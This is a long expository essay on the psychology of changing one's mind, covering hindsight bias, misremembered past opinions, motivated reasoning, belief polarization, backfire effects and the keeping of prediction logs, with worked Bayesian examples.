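Presidential elections give people a reason to change opinions they care about. In an American primary, party members often argue against a candidate they will campaign for a few months later. Grady and colleagues surveyed 602 Americans in May 2016, when Donald Trump had all but secured the Republican nomination and Hillary Clinton was well ahead of Bernie Sanders for the Democratic one. The researchers surveyed 414 of these people again just before the November election and 329 in January 2017. Each time, people rated the candidates from 0 (completely unfavourable) to 100 (completely favourable). In the later surveys, they also tried to recall their ratings from the previous survey.

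Democrats who did not back Clinton in May rated her 42 on average that month. By the autumn they rated her 51 and remembered rating her 47, so their memory had moved a little more than half as far as their opinion. Across all the candidates, people's autumn ratings were a better predictor of the May ratings they remembered than their actual May ratings were. Remembered ratings rose by 0.58 standard deviations for each standard deviation in the autumn rating, and by 0.37 for each one in the May rating. The January survey gave almost the same figures, 0.59 and 0.38.

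Part of this gap may have nothing to do with bias. People gave their current and remembered ratings within minutes of each other, in the same mood and with the same slider habits, which would make the two ratings more alike. Each rating is also only a rough measure of what a person feels. Wolfe and Williams had a comparison group, the students who read supportive articles, while the election study had none. But the two studies agree, and they have different weaknesses.

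People remembered whom they had supported much better than how they had felt. A Democrat might remember supporting Sanders but forget how little they had liked Clinton. In the autumn, about 90 percent of Democrats correctly recalled whether they had backed Clinton in the primary. Among Republicans, 87 percent of those who had supported Trump in the primary and 75 percent of those who hadn't recalled this correctly. Grady and colleagues had expected people to misremember having always supported the eventual nominee. Democrats made this mistake no more often than the opposite one. Republicans seemed to make it more often (25 percent against 13), but the difference was not statistically significant.

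In January, Grady and colleagues explained to people how a current opinion can distort the memory of an old one, and asked whether this might have happened to them. Only 24 percent said it might have. Some of the others may have been right, because anyone whose opinions had stayed the same had nothing to misremember. The researchers also counted people whose answers did not mention memory as denying the possibility. But confidence was not a good guide to accuracy. The surer people were of their memory in the autumn, the more closely it followed their current opinion, though this effect was small.

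### When the outcome is known

Once people know an outcome, they also tend to think that it was more predictable than it was, or that they had predicted it better than they did. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff began the study of this tendency, called hindsight bias. In *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (1975), he gave people short accounts of unfamiliar historical events, such as the fighting in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas, who were raiding the northern frontier of Bengal.

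The account had four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. One group did not learn how the conflict ended. Four other groups each read that a different ending had happened, so at least three of them had false information. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been. People rated an ending as more likely if they had read that it happened. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but they still rated that outcome as more likely than people who did not know it did.

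Fischhoff called this "creeping determinism", a drift towards the view that whatever happened had to happen. Psychologists had already noticed, for example, that people retell the life of someone with a psychiatric diagnosis so that it seems to lead inevitably to the diagnosis, and that they search accident reports for a pattern that would have made the accident avoidable. But Fischhoff complained that this evidence was indirect or anecdotal, or came from people with a motive for seeing things that way. His own study asked about a war with the Gurkhas, in which hardly anyone in the 1970s had a stake.

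Fischhoff's readers had never made a prediction they could remember, so they were imagining what they would have thought. Researchers call this the hypothetical design. In the memory design, people make a real prediction, learn the outcome and then try to recall what they predicted. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth used the memory design in another 1975 paper, which asked people to recall the probabilities they had given to the possible results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. The two papers are easy to confuse. The LessWrong post *Hindsight bias* credits the Gurkha experiment to Fischhoff and Beyth, but a reader who searched their paper reported that it did not mention Gurkhas.

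Only the memory design can show directly that people misremember. Grady and colleagues describe a study of the 1984 American election that used this design. After the election, people remembered giving the winner a better chance than they had reported beforehand.

### Repeating the 1975 experiment

Blank, Musch and Pohl's *Hindsight Bias* counted more than 150 articles and book chapters and two meta-analyses on hindsight bias in the three decades after Fischhoff's paper. Roese and Vohs (2012) list studies of consumers, managers, auditors, entrepreneurs and athletic competitions. But researchers rarely repeated the original experiment, and those who did got conflicting results.

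Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found hindsight bias. People who knew an outcome gave it a higher probability than people who did not, by 0.60 standard deviations on average. If one person from each group judged the same outcome, the one who knew it had happened would give it the higher probability about two times in three.

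Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was 0.12 standard deviations, so someone who knew the outcome would give it a higher probability than someone who didn't only about 53 percent of the time. They conclude that Fischhoff's experiment does not replicate well. However, the range they give for the pooled effect, 0.07 to 0.37, is not centred on 0.12 as it normally would be, so one of these figures may be a misprint. If the range is correct, it excludes zero, which means they did find a small effect.

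FORRT's replication atlas lists one more attempt, by Pinto in 2024, which also found no significant difference. That makes two failures and one success, though Chen and colleagues had about twice as many participants as Seda and colleagues. Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff in which people read about a scientific study and judged how likely its result was to recur. The repeat had 608 participants and found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

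The failures therefore concern people who imagine what they would have predicted about remote events that mean little to them. They are a good reason to doubt that the effect is large in that situation, but not to doubt that people misremember predictions they really made, for which the evidence is stronger. In studies described in *On the Factors Shaping Numerical Real-World Estimation* (Kreis, 2025), people estimated the dates of historical events, the lengths of rivers, the heights of buildings and the populations of cities. After seeing the answers, they tended to recall their estimates as closer to the truth than they had been.

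Hindsight bias could matter a good deal when people judge others' decisions. *Looking Backward and Forward* (Bernstein, 2016) gives the example of the 2009 earthquake that killed about 300 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. A court sentenced a group of scientists and a former government official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public, although the risk had been very hard to judge at the time. An appeal court later cleared the scientists. Hindsight may have influenced the first verdict, but it is impossible to be sure, because the prosecutors objected partly to reassuring statements the group had made.

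### A by-product of learning

The traditional explanation of hindsight bias is anchoring. For example, someone guesses that a jam doughnut contains 15 grams of sugar and then learns that it contains 29. When asked later what they guessed, they start from 29, adjust downwards too little, and say 25.

Ulrich Hoffrage and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2000. People who learn the answer revise what they know about the subject. If they later cannot recall their original estimate, they estimate again using what they know now. The new estimate is better, and they mistake it for the original.

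Both explanations predict that people who learn the right answer will recall a better guess than they made. *Knowledge updating in real-world estimation* (Gross, Kreis and colleagues, 2023) tests them separately with an experiment in which people estimated the populations of countries and some were then given the populations of other countries. These people had not seen the answers to the questions they had been asked, so they had no number to be anchored to, but they had learned roughly how large countries tend to be. They later recalled their estimates as closer to the truth than they had been, and their estimates for new countries also improved. Other people saw the original countries' populations mislabelled as something else, such as film budgets, and showed neither the bias nor any improvement.

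*Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) repeated this with a more familiar subject, the sugar in food. It analysed the answers of 300 German speakers, who first estimated the sugar in 32 foods from photographs. One group then saw the correct figures for those foods, such as 8 grams for an 85-gram kiwi. A second group saw the figures for 32 other foods. A third saw the same numbers as the first group, but presented as the longitudes of European cities, with 8 as the longitude of Basel. A fourth read an unrelated text. Everyone then tried to recall their original estimates, and finally estimated the sugar in 32 new foods.

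The table shows how the average error changed, in grams. A negative number means the answers were closer to the truth than the original estimates.

| What people saw | Recalled estimates | Estimates for new foods |
|---|---|---|
| Correct figures for the same foods | −2.88 | −6.59 |
| Correct figures for other foods | −2.25 | −3.71 |
| The same numbers as longitudes | +0.87 | +0.52 |
| An unrelated text | +1.10 | −0.92 |

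The changes in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from no change. People therefore misremembered their estimates as more accurate than they were only when they had learned something about sugar. The effect was about as large when they learned about the sugar in other foods as when they learned the answers themselves, which anchoring cannot easily explain.

Half of the participants finished the experiment in 18 minutes or less, so the bias does not need weeks to develop. The people who read the unrelated text had the same few minutes to forget their estimates, but their memories did not drift towards the truth.

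The bias was also larger when people had more to learn. Their estimates were already fairly good for oils and fats, with an average error of about 7 grams among those who later saw the correct figures, and their recalled estimates improved by 1.9 grams. For drinks, the average error was 20 grams and the recalled estimates improved by 5.1 grams. Estimates for new foods followed the same pattern.

However, people cannot be recalling an estimate just by making it again. If they were, their recalled estimates would have improved as much as their new ones, but they improved much less. Participants also gave exactly the same figure as before in 33 to 40 percent of cases. Some of these matches may have been lucky guesses, since people like round numbers, but many were probably real memories. Kreis and her colleagues left these cases out of the figures in the table, and including them would make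 the bias about a third smaller. So some people remember their old estimate, others seem to retain a trace of it, and the rest rebuild it from what they now know.

Kreis and colleagues also admit that anchoring might have more influence if people saw each number just before recalling the matching estimate, instead of seeing all the numbers first, as they did in this experiment. In earlier studies, telling people that the answers were unreliable, or were only another person's guesses, reduced the bias without removing it. Kreis and colleagues take this as a sign that people absorb any usable number almost automatically, but it could also mean that a number influences people somewhat even when they do not believe it.

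The learning account probably applies to opinions as well. A student who has read that spanking does harm and cannot remember their earlier rating might judge the claim again with the article in mind. They would then recall something close to their new belief, even without assuming that their beliefs are stable. Ross's theory predicts the same result. The two accounts differ when people expect to have changed, as after a self-improvement programme, because judging the question again would not make anyone remember being worse than they were. The evidence from such programmes favours Ross's theory, but people may well both judge the question again and rely on their assumptions about whether they have changed.

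According to the learning account, hindsight bias is a side effect of something useful, and the people in these experiments did learn while showing it. Kreis points out that it can still do harm when people need to learn how uncertain they were. Someone who now knows how much sugar is in a doughnut is better informed, but if they think their guess was off by only 4 grams when it was off by 14, they will be too confident in their guess about the next food.

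*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (Fischhoff, 2025) similarly describes the bias as a failure to realise how much observing an event has changed one's view of the world. People who underestimate how much they had to learn are overconfident, and in the extreme they may have "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future". Complete surprises might prompt them to question their judgement, but they remember few such surprises. Fischhoff adds that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, which fits the reaction of Grady's voters when they read how memory distorts old opinions.

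### What happens to the surprise

People also misremember what they felt. Linda Levine studied supporters of Ross Perot, who ran for president in 1992, dropped out and re-entered the race several months later. Some turned against him when he withdrew but voted for him in the end. They later remembered being less angry about the withdrawal than they had said at the time, as Grady and colleagues recount. Those who never came back to him remembered their anger accurately. The feeling was anger rather than surprise, but a voter who forgot it would also have lost the best sign that they had once thought differently of Perot.

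Surprise should protect people against hindsight bias, because someone who is still surprised by an outcome can infer that they expected something else. But surprise also makes people look for an explanation, and an outcome seems more predictable once they have one, as Wilson and Gilbert noted. Pezzo (2003), in *Surprise, defence, or making sense*, combines these two effects. An expected outcome produces little hindsight bias, because there is nothing to explain. When an outcome is surprising, people try to make sense of it. If they succeed, the bias is usually larger. If they fail, they remain surprised, and the bias shrinks or even reverses, so that the outcome seems less predictable than it did beforehand.

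Pezzo reports four experiments that support a model distinguishing the surprise people feel at first from the surprise that remains after they have tried to explain what happened. Only the remaining surprise is associated with less hindsight bias. This suggests that people best remember the surprises they never managed to explain, and that the surprises that taught them something may be among the first they forget.

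In several papers, including one from 2009 on surprise and memory, the psychologist Ivan Ash tested rival theories of how people reconstruct their old judgements. Ash and Comer (2007) explain in *The role of expectation and memory in the hindsight bias effect* that all these theories assume people who cannot recall a judgement make it again, and that knowing the outcome affects the clues they use. The theories differ on how it affects those clues, and so on which outcomes should produce the most hindsight bias.

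In *Can Exposure to Post-outcome Information "Debias" the Hindsight Bias?*, Ash told people how a story ended, then gave some of them information that fitted the ending, some information that did not fit it, and others nothing further. The group given information that did not fit showed the largest hindsight bias, although such information might be expected to remind people that things could have gone differently. A possible reason, based on Pezzo's model, is that a puzzling detail gives people more to explain, and once they have explained it, the ending seems more inevitable than before. But the model also implies that a detail they could not explain would have had the opposite effect, so the result probably depends on how easily people could fit the information into the story.

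## How much of the resistance comes from what people want to believe?

The people who misjudged playing cards, poker chips and the sugar in doughnuts had no reason to prefer one answer, so something other than wishful thinking must have misled them. Outside the laboratory, people often do have a preference. A smoker would like to hear that smoking is safe, and a voter would like their candidate to be honest. In motivated reasoning, the conclusion a person wants to reach influences their thinking along with the evidence.

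Most research on how wishes affect belief still starts from the account in Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). Critics in the 1970s had argued that they could explain every supposed case of wishful thinking without the wish. For example, a student who blames a bad mark on the exam may have done well until then, which makes a bad exam the likelier explanation. Kunda replied that people who want a particular conclusion still try to be rational and look for a justification that would convince a neutral observer. In this account, the wish influences which memories and rules of reasoning come to mind. Someone who hopes to succeed at university may recall more of their past successes than their failures, without realising that they also know things that point the other way.

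On this account, people come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". Suppose the woman walking to the bakery is very hungry. When she sees the dark window, she might think of mornings when the baker was working at the back, and estimate that the window is dark 40 percent of the time when the shop is open, instead of 20. Her odds that the bakery is open would then fall from 9:1 to 9:2, leaving her with a credence of 0.82 instead of 0.69. The mornings she remembers really happened, so she doesn't feel she is ignoring anything. But when she reaches the locked door and reads the notice, she will have no memories that could explain them if the bakery were open, and she will accept that it is closed.

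Kunda counted any wish about the outcome as a motive. Others think a wish distorts reasoning only when it involves a person's sense of who they are. A coffee drinker may resist news that coffee is unhealthy because they enjoy coffee, or because being a coffee drinker is part of their identity. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) think identity best predicts how strong the effect will be, but say researchers have not yet established whether it accounts for every case.

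### Moving apart on the same evidence

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiment on the subject. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies the experimenters had invented, one concluding that the death penalty deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing. Afterwards, supporters said they believed more strongly in deterrence, and opponents said they believed in it less. Psychologists call this divergence attitude polarization, or belief polarization.

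After reading one study, both sides usually moved towards its conclusion, though they moved further if they already agreed with it. Supporters who read the unfavourable study second were the exception. They became slightly more convinced of deterrence than they had been before reading it. Lord and colleagues did not report how much individuals varied, so this small rise may have been due to chance.

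The larger problem is that the participants rated their own change, on a scale from −8 to +8. Polarization mostly disappears when experimenters measure people's views before and after they see the evidence, perhaps partly because people misremember where they started. *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?* (Haydar, 2025) suggests another reason, which is that people who say they have become more convinced may be showing support for their side.

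Charles Taber and Milton Lodge published another experiment in 2006, on gun control and affirmative action. Participants tended to choose arguments from their own side and rated arguments they agreed with as stronger. They spent longer on the arguments they disliked, mostly thinking of objections. Those with strong opinions and a good knowledge of politics tended to end up with more extreme views.

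This result doesn't depend on people's memory of their earlier views. But where participants chose what to read, the two sides did not see the same evidence. Someone who has read six good arguments for gun control and two against may be right to favour it more, although they should allow for having chosen the arguments themselves. Scrutinising an unwelcome argument more closely is also not always a sign of wishful thinking, because someone with good reason to be confident in their view should expect an argument against it to contain a mistake.

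### When moving apart is reasonable

If two people agree on how likely a piece of evidence is under each hypothesis, Bayes' rule multiplies both their odds by the same number, so their beliefs must move in the same direction, however far apart they started. They can rationally move in opposite directions only if they disagree about something else that affects what the evidence means.

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) illustrates this with an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is.

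They then apply the idea to the death penalty experiment. Alice has a credence of 0.8 that the death penalty deters crime, but only 0.2 that most experts agree with her. Bob has a credence of 0.2 that it deters crime and 0.8 that most experts think it does, so he too thinks the experts are probably against him. Both believe that studies find the truth 90 percent of the time when the experts are right. They also believe that when the experts are wrong, the experts' prejudice interferes with the research, and a study is equally likely to come out either way.

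Now they read one study on each side. If the experts are right, the chance of getting these two results in this order is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the experts are wrong, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

| The death penalty deters crime | Most experts think it does | Alice's credence before | Chance of the two results | Alice's credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| yes | no | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
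| no | yes | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| no | no | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Alice's credence in deterrence rises from 0.80 to 0.88, and by the same reasoning Bob's falls from 0.20 to 0.12. Conflicting studies are a sign that the experts are wrong, and Alice and Bob each think the experts disagree with them, so each takes the conflict as support for their own view. Neither has made a mistake, and their credences would move this way even if neither wanted to believe a particular answer.

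The philosopher Mandelbaum (2018), in *Troubles with Bayesianism*, finds these starting assumptions hard to believe, because people usually overestimate how many others agree with them. If Alice's credence that the experts share her view were 0.8, the same two studies would lower her credence in deterrence from 0.80 to 0.69, and she and Bob would move closer together. But Jern and colleagues cite research suggesting that people sometimes think their views are unusual. They claim only that the experiment cannot rule out their explanation. Going further would require asking participants beforehand what they thought the experts believed.

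To check that their examples were not extremely rare cases, Jern and colleagues also took three kinds of situation in which rational people's beliefs can move apart and filled in the probabilities at random. Between 5 and 12 percent of the random cases produced polarization. So polarization can happen without specially chosen probabilities, but Bayes' rule gives no reason to expect it most of the time.

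Other beliefs about the people who disagree can have a similar effect. The abstract of *How Beliefs Persist Amid Controversy* (2025) lists several ways people hold on to a view that millions reject. For instance, they may think the others are ignorant or biased, or that nobody can know the answer. People can think these things without wanting their view to be true, though wanting it to be true might make these explanations more appealing.

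### Is some updating irrational by any standard?

Mandelbaum accepts that Bayesians may be able to explain polarization on mixed evidence, but argues that they cannot explain people who accept evidence against a belief and then hold the belief more strongly. Doing so violates Bayes' rule, whatever the person believed beforehand.

The main example is an experiment Daniel Batson published in 1975. Participants read an article that the *New York Times* had supposedly refused to print at the request of the World Council of Churches. The article said scholars in Jordan had found letters in which the writers of the New Testament admitted that Jesus was not the son of God. Christians who did not believe the article held their faith as strongly as before, while those who said they believed it became more certain that Jesus was the son of God.

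Jern and colleagues suggested a rational explanation for Batson's result. Someone with a Christian worldview may expect believers to face attacks on their faith, so another attack fits what they believe. With the probabilities Jern and colleagues chose, such a person's credence would rise from 0.82 to 0.87. Mandelbaum replies that this explanation works for people who see the article as an attack, but not for people who accept that the letters are real.

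Mandelbaum's own explanation is that people have a "psychological immune system". Evidence against a belief hurts, most of all when the belief is part of how someone sees themselves, and the mind responds by strengthening the belief, much as the body fights an infection. When a belief matters less, people keep it because that is easier than changing it. That is how Mandelbaum explains experiments in which people formed a theory about whether good firefighters take more risks, and kept it despite strong evidence for the opposite. Few people have a stake in how cautious firefighters are, so these experiments suggest that people can resist evidence even when they don't want a particular conclusion to be true.

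The argument about Batson's believers is sound if they really accepted the letters. But Haydar points out that only 12 Christians in the experiment said they believed the article, all from one youth programme for high school girls in New Jersey, and that nobody has properly replicated the result. They may also have said the article was true without taking in what would follow if it were.

Mandelbaum lists six other experiments as examples of the same effect, but at least four of them gave people evidence on both sides, so they cannot show what people do after accepting evidence against their view. In one of the four, people read one study that linked coffee to a disease and another that found no link. Heavy coffee drinkers didn't change how strongly they believed in the link, while people who drank no coffee came to believe in it more strongly.

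Haydar also suggests an explanation for such cases that doesn't abandon Bayes' rule altogether. People can't weigh everything they know each time they consider a question, so they work with a sample. Evidence they have often used before is easier to retrieve, so it appears in the sample more often. A person might sincerely accept the article about the letters, then consider whether Jesus was the son of God and think mostly of the reasons they have always had. They would reason soundly from that sample, but it would include little of the new evidence.

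This is plausible, but until someone can say in advance which evidence will come to mind, Haydar's theory can explain almost any failure to change one's mind. The stronger part of the reply is that people often do revise beliefs that matter to them, which is hard to explain with the immune system theory. Haydar also mentions research in which Americans gave much more moderate answers to factual questions about politics when they could earn small sums for being right, so at least some of the original partisan answers were probably not what people really believed.

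### Limited attention or a wish?

Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, compared these explanations directly, using a task in which ideal reasoners' beliefs should diverge. They asked 314 American adults to imagine a doctor diagnosing a patient with one of four diseases, two of them variants of an "allozedic" disease and two of a "hypozedic" one. Participants saw how common each variant was. The allozedic type was more common overall for half of them, and the hypozedic type for the other half.

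Then two test results came back, one for each type. Each test was right 70 percent of the time, and they could not both be right. For half the participants, the results named the more common variant of the type they already favoured and the rarer variant of the other type. The result naming the common variant was more likely to be correct, so an ideal reasoner would raise their credence in the favoured type from 0.65 to 0.83. The other half saw the same results but had different frequencies in mind, so for them the results favoured the opposite type.

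About 45 percent of people in this condition became more confident, compared with 31 percent in a control condition where the results should have made no difference. But on average, confidence rose barely more than in the control condition, so people polarized less than they should have. In a different condition, where an ideal reasoner's confidence would have dropped to 0.50, people became much less certain.

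Gelpí and colleagues fitted several models to the answers. One represents an ideal reasoner who considers all the possibilities at once. The others represent people who keep only a limited number of hypotheses in mind and replace the unlikely ones as evidence comes in. A model with two hypotheses fitted best, explaining the data about nine times as well as the ideal one. Someone thinking about only two of the four diseases often hasn't considered the one the evidence favours, so they usually change their mind less than they should.

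People have no reason to prefer that a stranger has one made-up disease rather than another, so a second experiment, with 1,206 people, gave some participants a reason to prefer one answer. Participants read about a problem in their home state, such as acid lakes, which had either a human or a natural cause. For some of them, dealing with one of the causes would raise their taxes by 5 percent. This made the outcome seem more relevant to them but had no significant effect on how they updated their beliefs. The models that included a bias towards the cheaper answer fitted the data worse than the one without.

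However, the tax rise was imaginary, so people had only a weak motive to distort the evidence, and it is not surprising that they didn't. Politics did affect what people believed before they saw any test results, with liberals and moderates more inclined than conservatives to blame human activity for the acid. Gelpí and colleagues suggest that motives may influence which existing knowledge people bring to a question more than how they weigh new evidence. This is close to Kunda's idea of a biased search through memory.

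### Separating the wish from the earlier belief

When someone distrusts news that is bad for their party, it is hard to tell whether they dislike the news or just find it unlikely. Michael Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* describes a way to separate the two. Thaler asked Americans factual questions on politically charged subjects, such as crime and immigration. For each question, they gave the figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.

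Then they received a message saying either that the true answer was higher than their figure or that it was lower. It came from "True News", which was always right, or from "Fake News", which was always wrong, and they had to judge which. Suppose the message says "higher". True News would send it if the answer is higher, and Fake News would send it if the answer is lower. The person thinks each possibility has a 50 percent chance, so the message is equally likely from both sources, and by Bayes' rule it is no evidence about which one sent it. This is true whatever the person believed about crime beforehand, because their figure already reflects that belief.

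Thaler found that people trusted messages more when the content suited their politics. This held for messages about immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws.

Partisans shading their middle figure in their party's favour cannot explain Thaler's result. Anyone who did so would think the truth was probably less favourable than they had said, and so should have trusted the unwelcome messages more. Thaler found the opposite. The result is the best evidence that wishes themselves affect how people judge information, at least when they have nothing else to go on. Most evidence leaves less room for wishes than a message from an unknown source does.

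People may also learn more from good news about themselves than from bad. In 2011 Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan asked participants to estimate their chance of suffering misfortunes such as a robbery or Alzheimer's disease. They then showed participants the average risk for similar people and asked for a new estimate. Participants changed their estimates more when the average was lower than their first estimate, which was good news, than when it was higher.

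Punit Shah, Adam Harris and colleagues argued in 2016 that the method could produce this pattern by itself, because people estimate their own risk but then learn the average risk. Suppose a man whose father had a certain disease puts his own risk at 30 percent and the average at 15. He then learns that the average is 20. The experimenters would class this as good news, since 20 is less than 30. But the disease is more common than he thought, so he should raise his own estimate, to about 38 percent if his family history multiplies the odds as much as he had assumed. If he does, he will seem to have responded to good news in the wrong direction.

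Errors like this do not necessarily cancel out. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, unbiased people could appear optimistic. The researchers also ran five experiments comparing people's updates with those Bayes' rule required, and found no evidence of optimistic updating. Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the bias had survived three further tests. In 2022 Jason Burton, Harris, Shah and Ulrike Hahn found the same lopsided pattern for events that were neither good nor bad. Nobody can be optimistic about a neutral event, so at least some of the pattern must come from the method.

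Economists have tried to avoid the problem by giving people signals of known strength, so that Bayes' rule gives the right answer. David Eil and Justin Rao (2011) told people how they compared with others in intelligence and looks. People followed Bayes' rule fairly closely when the news was good, but responded more erratically when it was bad. In a neutral task, they responded similarly to news in either direction. But Alexander Coutts (2019) compared news about people's abilities, about money and about neutral matters, and found much the same uneven updating in all three. It is therefore much less certain than it seemed in 2011 that people favor good news about themselves.

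### How often do people resist?

Some people worry that correcting a false belief will strengthen it, a result called the backfire effect. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler made it famous in 2010 with an experiment in which conservatives who read a correction became more likely to believe that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on 52 issues with more than 10,100 participants and found none. In 2021 Nyhan wrote that backfire does not explain why false political beliefs last so long.

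Corrections usually work, at least for a while. Some people do end up more convinced than they began, but when hundreds of people rate a claim twice, a few will rate it higher the second time by chance.

In an experiment published in 2019, Stephanie Anglin tested whether people resist evidence that is all on one side. Americans read invented research summaries on religion, gun control or the death penalty. Unlike Lord's participants, each person saw only findings that supported their view or only findings that opposed it. People shifted towards the evidence, even when it contradicted their view. According to Hobart and William Smith Colleges, Anglin was so surprised that she checked whether she had coded the data wrongly. She has since argued that there was little reason to expect two contradictory studies to change anyone's mind.

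Anglin and three former students replicated the finding in 2025, with experiments on the death penalty, gun control and the link between video games and aggression. In many cases the change in participants' views was still there the next day. A next-day rating is a better test than one taken minutes after the reading, though over a month Swire-Thompson's participants lost much of what they had learned.

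Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2025), in *When the Shot Backfires*, think it is too soon to conclude that clear evidence overcomes resistance. They argue that Anglin's topics may not have threatened people much, and that her participants could easily tell what the experimenters were looking for because they answered the same direct questions before and after reading. Their own two experiments, with 1,576 people in total, were about violent video games and measured belief in a less obvious way. Participants read summaries of research that found either that such games increase aggression or that they have no effect.

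People who played little or not at all moved towards whichever conclusion they read. Frequent players kept believing that the games do not increase aggression. Among the heaviest players, those who read that the games increase aggression came to believe that they reduce it.

This is the kind of backfire that Wood and Porter could not find, and it appeared among the people with the most to lose, as a theory of motivated reasoning predicts. But the heaviest players also have some reason, apart from their wishes, to doubt a few research summaries, because they have spent thousands of hours playing and may know dozens of other players, most of whom are not violent. That could explain why they did not change their minds, but not why they moved the other way. They may have distrusted the researchers so much that they took the claim as a sign that the opposite was true, but Seetahul and Greitemeyer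 think they distanced themselves from the claim to defend themselves against a threat.

Politics seems to have a similar influence. *Thinking about Believing* describes a study in which evidence weakened both political and non-political beliefs, but was more likely to change the non-political ones. *Facts Won't Save Us*, from the International Society for the Science of Existential Psychology, summarises experiments by Kossowska and colleagues in which people near the political centre changed their beliefs more than people at either extreme.

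Some of this resistance would occur even if people had no wish to keep their beliefs. Evidence that is four times as likely if a belief is false should lower a credence of 0.70 to 0.37, but a credence of 0.99 only to 0.96. If people at the extremes are more certain, they should therefore move less. A researcher who attributes their resistance to what they want to believe would have to show that they moved less than their certainty justified.

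Scientists are a useful comparison because they have a professional stake in their beliefs. UC Merced's *Prof. Paul Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists' Beliefs in New Study* (2021) describes a study in which psychologists moved their beliefs towards the evidence from replications of research in their field. They moved just as far when the results contradicted their expectations as when they did not. McDiarmid's thesis, *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, reports that psychologists changed their beliefs too little, both when they should have become more confident and when they should have become less so.

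If the psychologists had been protecting favourite findings, they should have changed their beliefs too little mainly when the news was bad. They also changed them too little when the news was good, which looks more like the conservatism people show in poker-chip experiments. However, they knew that someone was recording their answers, and some may have been glad to see a rival's finding fail.

### The failed prophecy

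A well-known story of people clinging to a refuted belief is about a small group near Chicago. Its leader, Dorothy Martin, said that beings from space had warned her of a great flood on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue the faithful. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter sent observers to join the group undercover. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that when the flood did not come, the believers became more committed and began trying to win converts, which they had shown little interest in before. The book helped establish the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people are uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict and change some of them to relieve the discomfort.

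Thomas Kelly disputed this account in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), using newly available archive material. According to Kelly, the group had been seeking converts well before the predicted date of the flood, and afterwards Martin recanted, the members soon stopped recruiting, and the group broke up. Kelly also found that the researchers had interfered with the group. They made up psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted to causing some of the key events. Kelly concludes that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew this.

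If Kelly is right, the case is closer to one of people giving up a belief when the evidence is overwhelming. Martin did spend decades afterwards passing on messages from spiritual beings under the name Sister Thedra, so she kept her wider faith after the prediction failed. One would expect this of someone who had other reasons for the faith and could blame the failure on something other than the faith itself, such as having misunderstood the message.

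Even the original story was weak evidence about belief. Mandelbaum, who retells it in the traditional way, admits that nobody knows whether the members became more confident that the world would end. Trying to win converts shows commitment to a group, and people may recruit harder because they have begun to doubt. Mandelbaum also cites a review in which 12 of 13 groups recruited more and believed more strongly after a prophecy failed. Kelly's archive covers only one group, so it does not settle what happened in the others, but their recruiting is also weak evidence of stronger belief.

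Mandelbaum's other historical example has the same weakness. August Petermann, a German geographer, thought there was open sea around the North Pole. In 1875 two British ships set out for the pole and met solid ice. Petermann responded by campaigning for another expedition, and helped persuade an American newspaper owner to back one. He may have become more certain, as Mandelbaum supposes, or he may have become less certain and hoped another expedition would prove him right.

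## What helps a person notice that their view is being revised?

To notice that a view is being revised, a person has to compare an earlier belief with the present one. If August Petermann had written down how sure he was of an open polar sea before the ships sailed in 1875, and again after he heard about the ice, he could have checked whether the news made him more or less certain, and nobody would now have to guess. People can record a belief in advance, try to catch contrary evidence as it comes in, or look back deliberately afterwards. Psychologists have tested a few of these methods, but the evidence for many of the others is reports from people who use them.

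### Writing the belief down first

The simplest method is a prediction log. A person writes down a claim that will turn out true or false by a certain date, how confident they are in it, and a result that would count against it. Naming the result in advance makes it harder to explain away.

Suppose the woman who buys her bread at the bakery starts a log in January by writing that the shop will still be in business at the end of June, with a credence of 0.90. She adds that shorter opening hours would count against this, because she thinks a shop that is going to fail is three times as likely to cut its hours as one that isn't. She adds a row whenever something relevant happens and never changes an old one.

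| Date | What happened | How she weighed it | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | First estimate | | | 0.90 |
| 10 February | The shop cuts its hours | 3 times as likely if it is going to close | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 3 March | It advertises for an assistant | Twice as likely if it is going to survive | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 18 April | The landlord advertises the premises | 12 times as likely if it is going to close | 0.86 | 0.33 |
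| 20 May | It closes | Settles the question | 0.33 | 0 |

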